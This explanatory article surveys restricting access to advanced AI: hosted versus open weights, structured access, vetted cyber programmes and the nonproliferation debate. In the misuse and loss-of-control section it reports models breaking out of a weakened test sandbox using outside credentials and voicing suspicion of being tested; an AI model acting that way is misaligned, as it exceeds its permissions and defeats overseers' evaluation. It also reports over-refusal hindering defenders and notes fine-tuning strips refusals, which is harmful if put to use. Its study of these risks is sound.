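# Restricting access to advanced AI: controlled interfaces, the nuclear comparison, and technology that runs on ordinary hardware

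## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

Restricting access to an AI model means limiting who can use it, what they can use it for, and whether anyone outside the company that made it can hold a copy. The three largest American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keep their newest flagship models on servers they control, and Anthropic sells the version of its best model with the fewest safeguards only to organisations it has checked. Other developers, including Mistral in France and Moonshot AI in China, publish models as files that anyone may download. Governments sometimes restrict access too. In June 2026 the United States temporarily limited the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

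How much any of this can achieve depends on what a model physically is.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how much priority it gives to different aspects of its input. A fairly short program turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate the next fragment of a reply. Mistral Large 4, which Mistral published in the autumn of 2026, has a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary electronics shop.

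Finding the right numbers is called training. The developer starts from random values, feeds in huge amounts of text, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. For a large model, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of building some of the most capable systems of that time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

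Using the finished weights is called inference, and each use costs very little compared with training. Anthropic charges customers $40 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable model on general sale. The developer pays the large cost of training once, and anyone who gets hold of the weights file has the model without paying that cost. They still need hardware to run it, and a model with a trillion parameters needs a bank of data-centre chips rather than a laptop.

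A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can change its rules or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. It loses this control once it publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, come with "no undo button", because people can copy the file and pass it on indefinitely, to machines that the developer cannot see. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, makes the same point about sharing information with a few chosen recipients, since whoever shares it cannot take it back and has no guarantee that the recipients will keep it to themselves.

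Whoever has the weights can also alter them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and it can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese developers allegedly used them for military purposes.

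(People often call such models "open source", which claims too much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.)

### From internal use to public download

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". The most restrictive is to train a model and let only the company's own staff use it. Anthropic had three such models in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, revealed them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR knew them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished between July and October, and all three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November.

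A company can restrict a model to its own staff and still use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable of these systems estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence of real output, but they do show that staff were using the model heavily. Outsiders have few ways to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

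A developer can instead admit vetted users, whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic currently does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research apply through one of two verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos without cyber verification through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

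Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the same day and is open to everyone through Anthropic's apps and an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. This makes it a hosted model, meaning that customers can use it but never hold the weights. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable, automated classifiers check for requests to break into computer systems, write code that exploits a security flaw, or help with most kinds of biology research. When they detect one, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic can adjust these safeguards at any time. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong.

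A model's place in this range can change quickly. Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos-class models and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later it made one generally available, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June.

Publishing a model's weights is the only step that nobody can reverse. Mistral reports that a recent open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three standard tests, the highest rate among open-weight models by the company's own figures. It also warns that the weights don't include the protections on its own API, so anyone who runs a copy has to build their own. Copies do keep the refusals that Mistral trained into the weights, but whoever has a copy can train them out.

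### How developers came to divide

OpenAI made the first widely debated decision of this kind in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text at some length, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has more than 600 times as many.

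In 2020, OpenAI dropped the idea of eventual publication with GPT-3 and offered the model through an API to users it had approved. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane describes this arrangement and calls it structured access. OpenAI's rules excluded certain applications, including targeted political advertising. Because every request passed through its servers, OpenAI could watch for violations and cut users off. It chose this approach partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about the mass production of disinformation.

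When Bommasani and colleagues scored the flagship models of ten major developers in 2023, three of the developers had published weights: Meta for Llama 2, Stability AI for an image generator, and Hugging Face as host of BLOOMZ, which an open research collaboration had built. The other seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had not.

Chinese companies have since become some of the most important publishers of model weights, and they have their own commercial motives. Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that this could make business sense because other organisations would run the model on their own machines, spreading K3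 far beyond what Moonshot could serve.

By late 2026 the strongest models were hosted. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November, including Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and three models in Google's Gemini 4 family, none of which can be downloaded. Even Alibaba, which has published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, offered its new Qwen4-Max only through an API. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads the composite index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and that at the next setting down it ties with its main rivals at 62.

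Open-weight models rank next, behind the hosted ones. Mozilla found that on 1 September the top four models on an earlier version of the same index were hosted and the next four were open-weight, with the best hosted model three points ahead of the best open-weight one. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so those scores can't be compared with the November ones. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 roughly matches the best open-weight model on the index. Mozilla also cites a measure by the research group Epoch AI that puts open-weight models about four months behind on average.

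### Deny, delay, deter

A restriction can succeed to different degrees, and people who argue about whether "restriction works" often have different degrees in mind. The strongest restrictions *deny* a capability, so the people they are meant to exclude never get it. Others *delay* it, so those people get it later. The weakest only *deter* casual users, and anyone who makes a real effort gets through.

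Microsoft's restriction on its chatbot DialoGPT was only a deterrent. The developers worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but Shevlane observes that users could find substitutes online. OpenAI instead delayed the release of GPT-2, holding back the full model for about nine months.

Denial is harder to illustrate because it depends on what the developer is denying. Suppose that Anthropic's vetting never fails and no one ever steals the weights of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has then denied outsiders that model for good, but not necessarily the model's level of skill at finding software flaws, since another company may publish a model that is just as capable. Open-weight models are only months behind, so even perfect control over one model may only delay the spread of what it can do.

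How restricted a model is also depends on who is trying to get access. A check that stops a teenager may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, which can try to steal the weights. Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights, and set up separate, highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

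The test for each strategy below is whether it denies, delays or deters access. Each assessment has to specify the capability and the people the restriction is meant to keep from it.

### Misuse and loss of control

Developers restrict access with two dangers in mind. The more familiar one is misuse, where a model makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave this as the reason for its safeguards, warning that without them people could use the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anthropic guards cybersecurity and biology most closely.

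The other danger is that a model itself acts outside human control, regardless of what its user wanted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a debate over whether models could escape control "with catastrophic consequences". To test for small versions of this, Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline suggests rapid improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

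Vetting does little about this second danger. A well-intentioned hospital could still run a model that goes beyond its instructions, and the risk begins inside the developer's offices, before any decision about release. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers helps somewhat, because the developer can shut down a hosted model that misbehaves, whereas no one can shut down every copy of a published one. Still, most of the debate over access concerns misuse.

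Four views dominate the debate over access to advanced AI. Supporters of a controlled interface want developers to keep the weights and let people use the model through that interface, under rules the developer can enforce and revise. Advocates of lasting nonproliferation, a term taken from nuclear policy, want to permanently keep the most dangerous capabilities from most people. A third group expects those capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and wants to delay this so that defenders can prepare. Proponents of open release would publish the weights and focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse.

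## The case for access only through a controlled interface

The fullest argument for keeping a model on its developer's servers dates from 2022, when few developers had tried this with a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3. Shevlane, writing at the University of Oxford, wanted AI researchers to ask what other people should be able to do with a model, which is a separate matter from what those people know about it. He thought researchers were wrong to focus on whether to publish the code, the weights, or only a description of the method.

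His answer is structured access, which covers any arrangement in which the developer controls how people interact with a model. The controls have to make harmful use difficult and stop people from getting around them by altering the model or building their own version.

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

The first of the argument's four premises is that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights. With the right computer, they can also use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics.

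Sharing only part of the information works well for facts, as when a government reveals how many nuclear warheads it has and keeps other details secret. Shevlane's next premise is that it works badly for instructions, such as a weapon's blueprint or a program's code, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. People can't use the technology at all until they have enough of the instructions, and then they can use it for anything, so there is "no sweet spot" where they know just enough to do good.

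Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, *DialoGPT*, 2019). Withholding the code that produced its text blocked harmless replies as well as offensive ones, and users who found substitute code online could get both. Shevlane accepts that people determined enough to find a substitute might be more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise way to control what they do.

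The third premise, that information spreads and nobody can take it back, matters because developers are bad at predicting what a model will do once it is in use. The harm a model does may depend on things that change later, such as what other tools exist or how many people want to misuse it. In his summary of the argument, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them.

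Finally, a developer can let people use a tool in limited ways without giving them the information behind it. This doesn't even require an API. DeepMind at first shared AlphaFold 2's predictions about the structure of COVID-19 with biologists but kept the model itself.

If all four premises hold, a developer that wants people to benefit from a model but also wants to prevent some of its uses should keep the weights and provide access through a controlled interface. The argument gives no reason to host a model that could do little harm. Shevlane concedes that many academic laboratories couldn't afford the servers and staff needed for hosting, and suggests a shared platform that would host models for many developers.

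### Controls on use and controls on copying

Structured access needs two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, determines who can use a model and for what. Some use controls are part of the software, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a second model that filters its answers. Others are procedures, such as vetting customers and banning certain applications.

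Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to use its model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data, but this would make the model worse at everything that involves medicine. It could instead turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool, and leave the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else.

OpenAI relied heavily on procedures to control how customers used GPT-3. It generally allowed them to extract keywords from a document, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It didn't want customers to build chatbots that would discuss any topic, but a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was probably acceptable. A customer could build one by placing each question after a few sample exchanges, including one where the chatbot declined to discuss an American election. OpenAI could see the text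 that the customer's software sent, so it could in theory notice if the chatbot went off topic.

Modification and reproduction controls stop users from changing the model or making another one without the restrictions. Controls on use are weak without them, since users can fine-tune a published model to stop refusing requests. If the developer also publishes the training code and data, users can repeat the training without the safety steps. Vetting customers fails too, because an approved customer can give the model file to someone who would have been turned down.

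Developers can try to protect a model file that sits on someone else's computer. Shevlane describes a method that adds extra weights so that any alteration ruins the model's performance, and another that makes the model work properly only with a secret key. He still calls such protection "an uphill struggle". Some products have to run the model on the device anyway, such as a self-driving car, which can't count on an internet connection.

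He doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access because structured access requires both kinds of control. OpenAI expected the smaller versions to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. He classes this as selective disclosure, where a developer decides which information to release but can't control what people then do with it.

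A host can make users log in, check who they are, and give different groups access to different abilities. It can keep records and look for patterns across requests that might each seem innocent. It can also limit how many requests a user sends, which slows distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If one feature turns out to be harmful, the host can withdraw it and leave the rest of the model in use. A publisher can choose who receives the model file and issue software keys that expire, but it can't see what users do with the model.

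OpenAI now relies on this kind of visibility in its cybersecurity programme. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. In April, OpenAI offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer requests and could look for flaws in a program without its source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit such models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, particularly those who come through another company's platform, because it knows less about who they are and what they are doing.

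### One request, three users

When a model finds the security flaws in a program, its answer is equally useful for repairing the program and for breaking into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows how a host can treat a request for such an answer differently depending on who sends it.

In October, Anthropic said that anyone, including users whose identity it has never checked, could use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The model cannot reliably verify who owns the code, so in practice much depends on what the user asks for next. If they ask to confirm a flaw by exploiting it, a classifier may intervene. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security researcher, describes this happening to him under an earlier version of the programme. An error message said his request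 appeared to violate Anthropic's policy and linked to an application form. He applied, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for work that could serve both attack and defence.

A defender who applies today as an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They describe their work and confirm certain security measures, including replacing their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If approved for the lowest tier, Defense Access, they can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

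Developing a full exploit requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Each organisation can give access to at most 75 people and has to confirm that it runs background checks. A third tier covers tests of critical systems like power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data in all tiers, and it can withdraw access at any time. It normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, though some organisations have an exemption. The defender can examine their own organisation's software, but a security firm needs separate permission to examine a client's. If the firm does this work as a managed service, the client receives a finished report and never sends the model a request or sees its raw output.

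Now suppose the third user has downloaded Mistral Large 4. They can send the same request to their own machine without showing anyone an ID. No outside classifier screens the request, and Mistral can't read any log of it. The user can fine-tune away any refusals, and later changes to Mistral's rules don't affect this copy. The only remaining limits are the model's skill and the cost of the hardware. A hospital or bank might have good reason to prefer this arrangement, since its code never leaves the building and no supplier can cut it off.

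If Anthropic's controls work, they deny the unverified user its model's help with exploits, though not the help that an open-weight model can give.

These controls also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded in August by creating two tiers for approved defenders, but in its coding app they get fewer refusals only if they turn the option on.

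### Is there a middle point after all?

Much of the case for hosting rests on the premise that developers cannot publish a version of a model that is useful for good purposes but useless for bad ones. If they could, they would have little reason to keep the weights private.

Publishing a smaller model doesn't selectively prevent misuse, because a smaller model is weaker at good and bad tasks alike. Shevlane rightly complained about GPT-2 that size is an imprecise control. But a smaller model may still be a sensible compromise. If a particular harm takes great skill and most everyday uses don't, a weaker model could offer most of the benefits at a fraction of the risk.

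Filtering the training data is a more serious challenge to the premise. A developer might leave out texts about dangerous viruses and then publish the complete weights. Users would have a model that worked well for nearly everything but lacked one dangerous ability. Shevlane points out that they could retrain it to learn what the developer had left out. But they would need to find suitable texts and know how to use them.

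How far this can go probably depends on whether the dangerous knowledge is separate from the useful knowledge. Most people who use a language model never need to know how to grow a virus. But a programmer has to find a security flaw before repairing it, and an attacker has to find the same flaw. The premise that dangerous and useful knowledge can't be separated therefore seems too strong as a general rule, but close to right for cybersecurity.

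Shevlane suggests another intermediate form of access, for researchers. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. The researcher would learn far more than an ordinary customer does, without holding a copy of the model. This supports his argument because the developer is still lending the model.

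A controlled interface still gives away some information about the model. Some interfaces reveal the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next fragments of text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators could use these probabilities to work out details such as the model's size and architecture. Even an interface that returns only text allows distillation, in which another model is trained on the answers.

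If a hosted model writes an exploit, the user can copy it and pass it on, and the provider can't retrieve it by closing their account. Revoking access is therefore most useful against someone who needs the model's help for weeks, such as a group working its way through a company's network, and much less useful against someone who needs only one good answer.

### What outside researchers need

Independent researchers object to hosting for a different reason. They need to study the most capable models to find out whether those models are safe, and an ordinary API hides most of what they want to see.

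For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their organisation had built. Another 22 used models that anyone could download, and only 6 relied on an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, relied on an API alone. The sample exaggerates how common insider access is, because the search began with papers published by AI companies and a few other research groups. Even so, seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all of them academics, said that access could decide whether they took on a project.

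Researchers also need to know how a developer made its model. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who published explanations of a model's behaviour based on an assumption about how the developer had trained it. The researcher later learned from several credible sources that the assumption was wrong, which made the explanations irrelevant.

The same limits affect audits, where outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor send requests and read the answers, from white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internals. A black-box auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible requests. They also can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it, so a model may look safe when only the filter is stopping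 harmful answers. White-box auditors can fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities that don't normally show, and can use its internal calculations to search for requests that defeat its safeguards.

Some people think audits don't always need deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and tests the system as it would behave in practice. These are good reasons to use black-box tests to find out how a product treats its customers, but they are less convincing for dangerous abilities, because an auditor who finds none may not have tried the right request.

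Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors work through an interface that prevents them from copying the model's weights. By their account, auditors can still run any analysis that full white-box access allows. A developer can therefore host a model without shutting researchers out, although it may still choose to exclude them.

Deeper access creates risks. Auditors often want a version of the model without safety training, because refusals can hide its abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious auditor could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. They suggest temporary accounts, records of everything an auditor does, and sessions at the developer's offices. They also propose three levels of access, with the deepest reserved for cases such as a sharp jump in a model's abilities.

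Outside evaluators also get little time. They had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Developers have reason to be nervous about third-party access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to list the dangers, which include theft of the model and stolen login details. Google, which has an obvious interest in the result, supported the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert propose agreeing on standard levels of access and matching security measures to each, so that developers and evaluators don't have to start from nothing every time.

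Agreeing on levels of access doesn't determine who gets each level. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended an access programme run with an independent intermediary, and Shevlane suggested that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to an API. Exceptions include government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, and pilot projects with METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator.

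Researchers who can't get permission can study an open-weight model instead. This was a poor substitute in 2023, when one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described the best downloadable models as significantly worse than the frontier, but it is a better one now that the gap is a matter of months. Open-weight models still don't help researchers study models that only a developer's own staff can use, as at Anthropic this autumn. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an online forum, warns that the gap between insiders and outsiders could grow, and argues that outside safety researchers should make closing it one of their top priorities. Even a very good research interface wouldn't help them do that until the developer let them use it on unreleased models.

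## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, permanently or for a time

A developer's controls cover only its own models, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without working safeguards. Supporters of lasting nonproliferation therefore want governments to prevent most people from gaining access to certain AI capabilities. Others share their fears but think governments can only delay the spread and should use the delay to prepare.

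Advocates of permanent and temporary restrictions both assume that enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try once it becomes easy, and that a single success could be catastrophic.

### Why small groups are the concern

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a detailed case for restriction. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They believe a similar group could do far worse with a model to guide it through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading the result.

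The Tokyo attack can also be read as evidence that nerve gas is impractical. One reader made this argument in reply to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a forum post in which Hendrycks (2025) summarised the paper. The reader said the cult had spent a lot of time on its gas and killed about as many people as a lone gunman might. This is a fair point about chemical weapons, but it applies less to a virus, which copies itself, so a small release can become a pandemic. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests, but those tests don't measure how much a model would help with practical laboratory work, or whether an amateur could grow the virus.

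Their other main worry is an attack on power grids or water systems. A hacker who made many digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. In 2025 only governments and highly skilled specialists could carry out attacks this sophisticated.

Hendrycks and colleagues would limit a technology if it helps attackers more than defenders and the damage could be catastrophic. They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more, even if criminals could use it. They consider it debatable whether to restrict technologies that favor attackers but cause only local harm.

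They would restrict dangerous capabilities in both biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a vaccine takes much longer than releasing a virus. The software that runs a power station or waterworks may go without security updates for years or even decades, because the operator can't shut the system down or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, is easier to defend, so their argument is much stronger for old industrial systems than for cybersecurity in general.

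Governments usually deal with dangerous rivals by threatening to retaliate. Much of *Superintelligence Strategy* is about how great powers could use such threats to stop each other from racing to build overwhelmingly powerful AI. Hendrycks argues in his post that deterrence doesn't work reliably against terrorists. If governments can't deter a group, they have to limit its capabilities.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

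A group could gain a dangerous capability by training a model on its own chips, obtaining weights someone else has trained, or getting a hosted model to help. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a barrier against each.

They call the first compute security, and want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A company selling such chips would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and even trusted owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, using cameras that reveal any tampering. Someone would also have to verify the disposal of obsolete chips so that nobody could quietly resell them.

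Some controls could be built into chips. A chip could work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and shut down if it had crossed a border without permission. It could also need regular electronic authorisation to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it harder to build a large computing cluster in secret.

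Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips partly because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They also cite research that found a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so tracking large shipments may not stop a group that already has the weights.

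The second barrier, information security, protects weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons. They don't think companies can realistically keep out a superpower's intelligence service. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

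If terrorism is the main concern, it is reasonable to worry more about the publication of a model's weights than about their theft by a rival government. That government has its own reasons to keep the model from terrorists, whereas publication gives it to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They accept that releasing weights has clear benefits, including for safety research, and would weigh the risks and benefits of less dangerous releases.

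The third barrier, which they call AI security, covers models that people can use through an interface. It includes most of the controls in structured access, plus "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. They also want governments to test the safeguards, because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. A developer whose model helped someone build such a weapon would be presumed partly liable.

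A government needs all three barriers because each one blocks only one route. Tracking every chip achieves little if a terrorist can get instructions for making a weapon from a hosted model, and even good safeguards on that model are of little use when he can download an equally capable one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any measure to be perfect, but they hope that several together will stop most attempts, since an attacker who gets past one may fail at the next. This works only if attackers have to face every measure, and those who download the weights can bypass some of them.

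### What if the world is vulnerable?

The argument has an older, more general form in philosophy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and others shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one so far through luck.

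Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments might try to ban research in nuclear physics, but students would guess the secret or foreign scientists would discover it independently. Governments might then confiscate glass and batteries, raid people's homes and pay informants. Many cities are destroyed even in this scenario, which Bostrom calls the optimistic version.

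Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police can't reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes, there is no dependable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

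If a dangerous capability spread widely, even a very small group of people willing to use it could cause frequent attacks. Suppose that one person in ten million belonged to this group, or about 800 people worldwide. If each had a 1% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, we would expect eight attacks a year. The threat of punishment would do little to deter attackers who were willing to die, so the police would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand.

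Bostrom acknowledges that a general ability to deal with inventions of this kind would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false, not that it's true. He also allows that a vulnerability may be temporary, since it ends if somebody develops an affordable way to prevent the damage.

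He also describes cheaper measures against particular dangers. For example, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. This wouldn't protect against every black ball, but it would make it harder for an attacker who knew how to make a virus to produce one, whatever software they used.

### Toner's shrinking uranium

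Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could help terrorists and that society isn't ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading would be ineffective and bad for freedom.

She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are most capable at the time. Training them takes more computing power each year, so only a few organisations can do it, and governments can watch those organisations. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the American power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive to train, but matching it becomes cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve.

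Preventing terrorism means keeping a fixed level of capability out of terrorists' hands. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the best one in the world, and a model that is good enough today will still be good enough when it costs a hundredth as much.

To show how this affects nonproliferation, Toner imagines that a small nuclear bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Later they would have to track much smaller quantities and many more people. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive while stopping fewer people. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology hasn't. She estimates that a capability that once needed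 one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

If she is right, cheaper AI weakens all three barriers that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Chip controls fail against a person with eight graphics chips in a basement. Guarding one company's weights doesn't help once dozens of others can afford to train an equivalent model, and the safeguards on a hosted model affect only the people who choose to use it.

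Toner doesn't reject the same tools for other purposes. Export controls could still limit who can build the largest training clusters, which contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips that report their location might help the United States and China each check that the other is keeping to an agreement. Both uses concern the frontier, where the number of organisations to watch stays small.

Her description of Hendrycks and colleagues as advocates of indefinite nonproliferation isn't quite fair, at least to the April 2025 version of their paper. They write twice that nonproliferation isn't a permanent defence and gives governments time to make society more resilient. But they give no date or condition for ending the controls, and their proposed ban on publishing expert-level virology models has no expiry date. They also say far more about maintaining the controls than about what to do in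 the meantime. The practical disagreement is about how long the controls can work, and therefore how urgently everyone else should prepare for them to fail.

### What to do with the time

Toner calls this limited period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what a capability will let attackers do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. They can also recognize the danger earlier by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for known biological threats had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create them.

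She would use the time for large projects, many of which don't involve AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching operators of power grids and other essential services about likely attacks and helping them change their systems. Governments could encourage companies to build the best new models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. Governments should also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

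To defend against biological weapons, Toner would screen orders for synthetic DNA, much as Bostrom suggests, and expand disease monitoring. She would also stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She is an expert in neither field and offers these measures only as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

Developers have since made this idea of a head start part of how they release models. Just Security describes Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos and OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders as ways to help defenders before malicious hackers get the same abilities.

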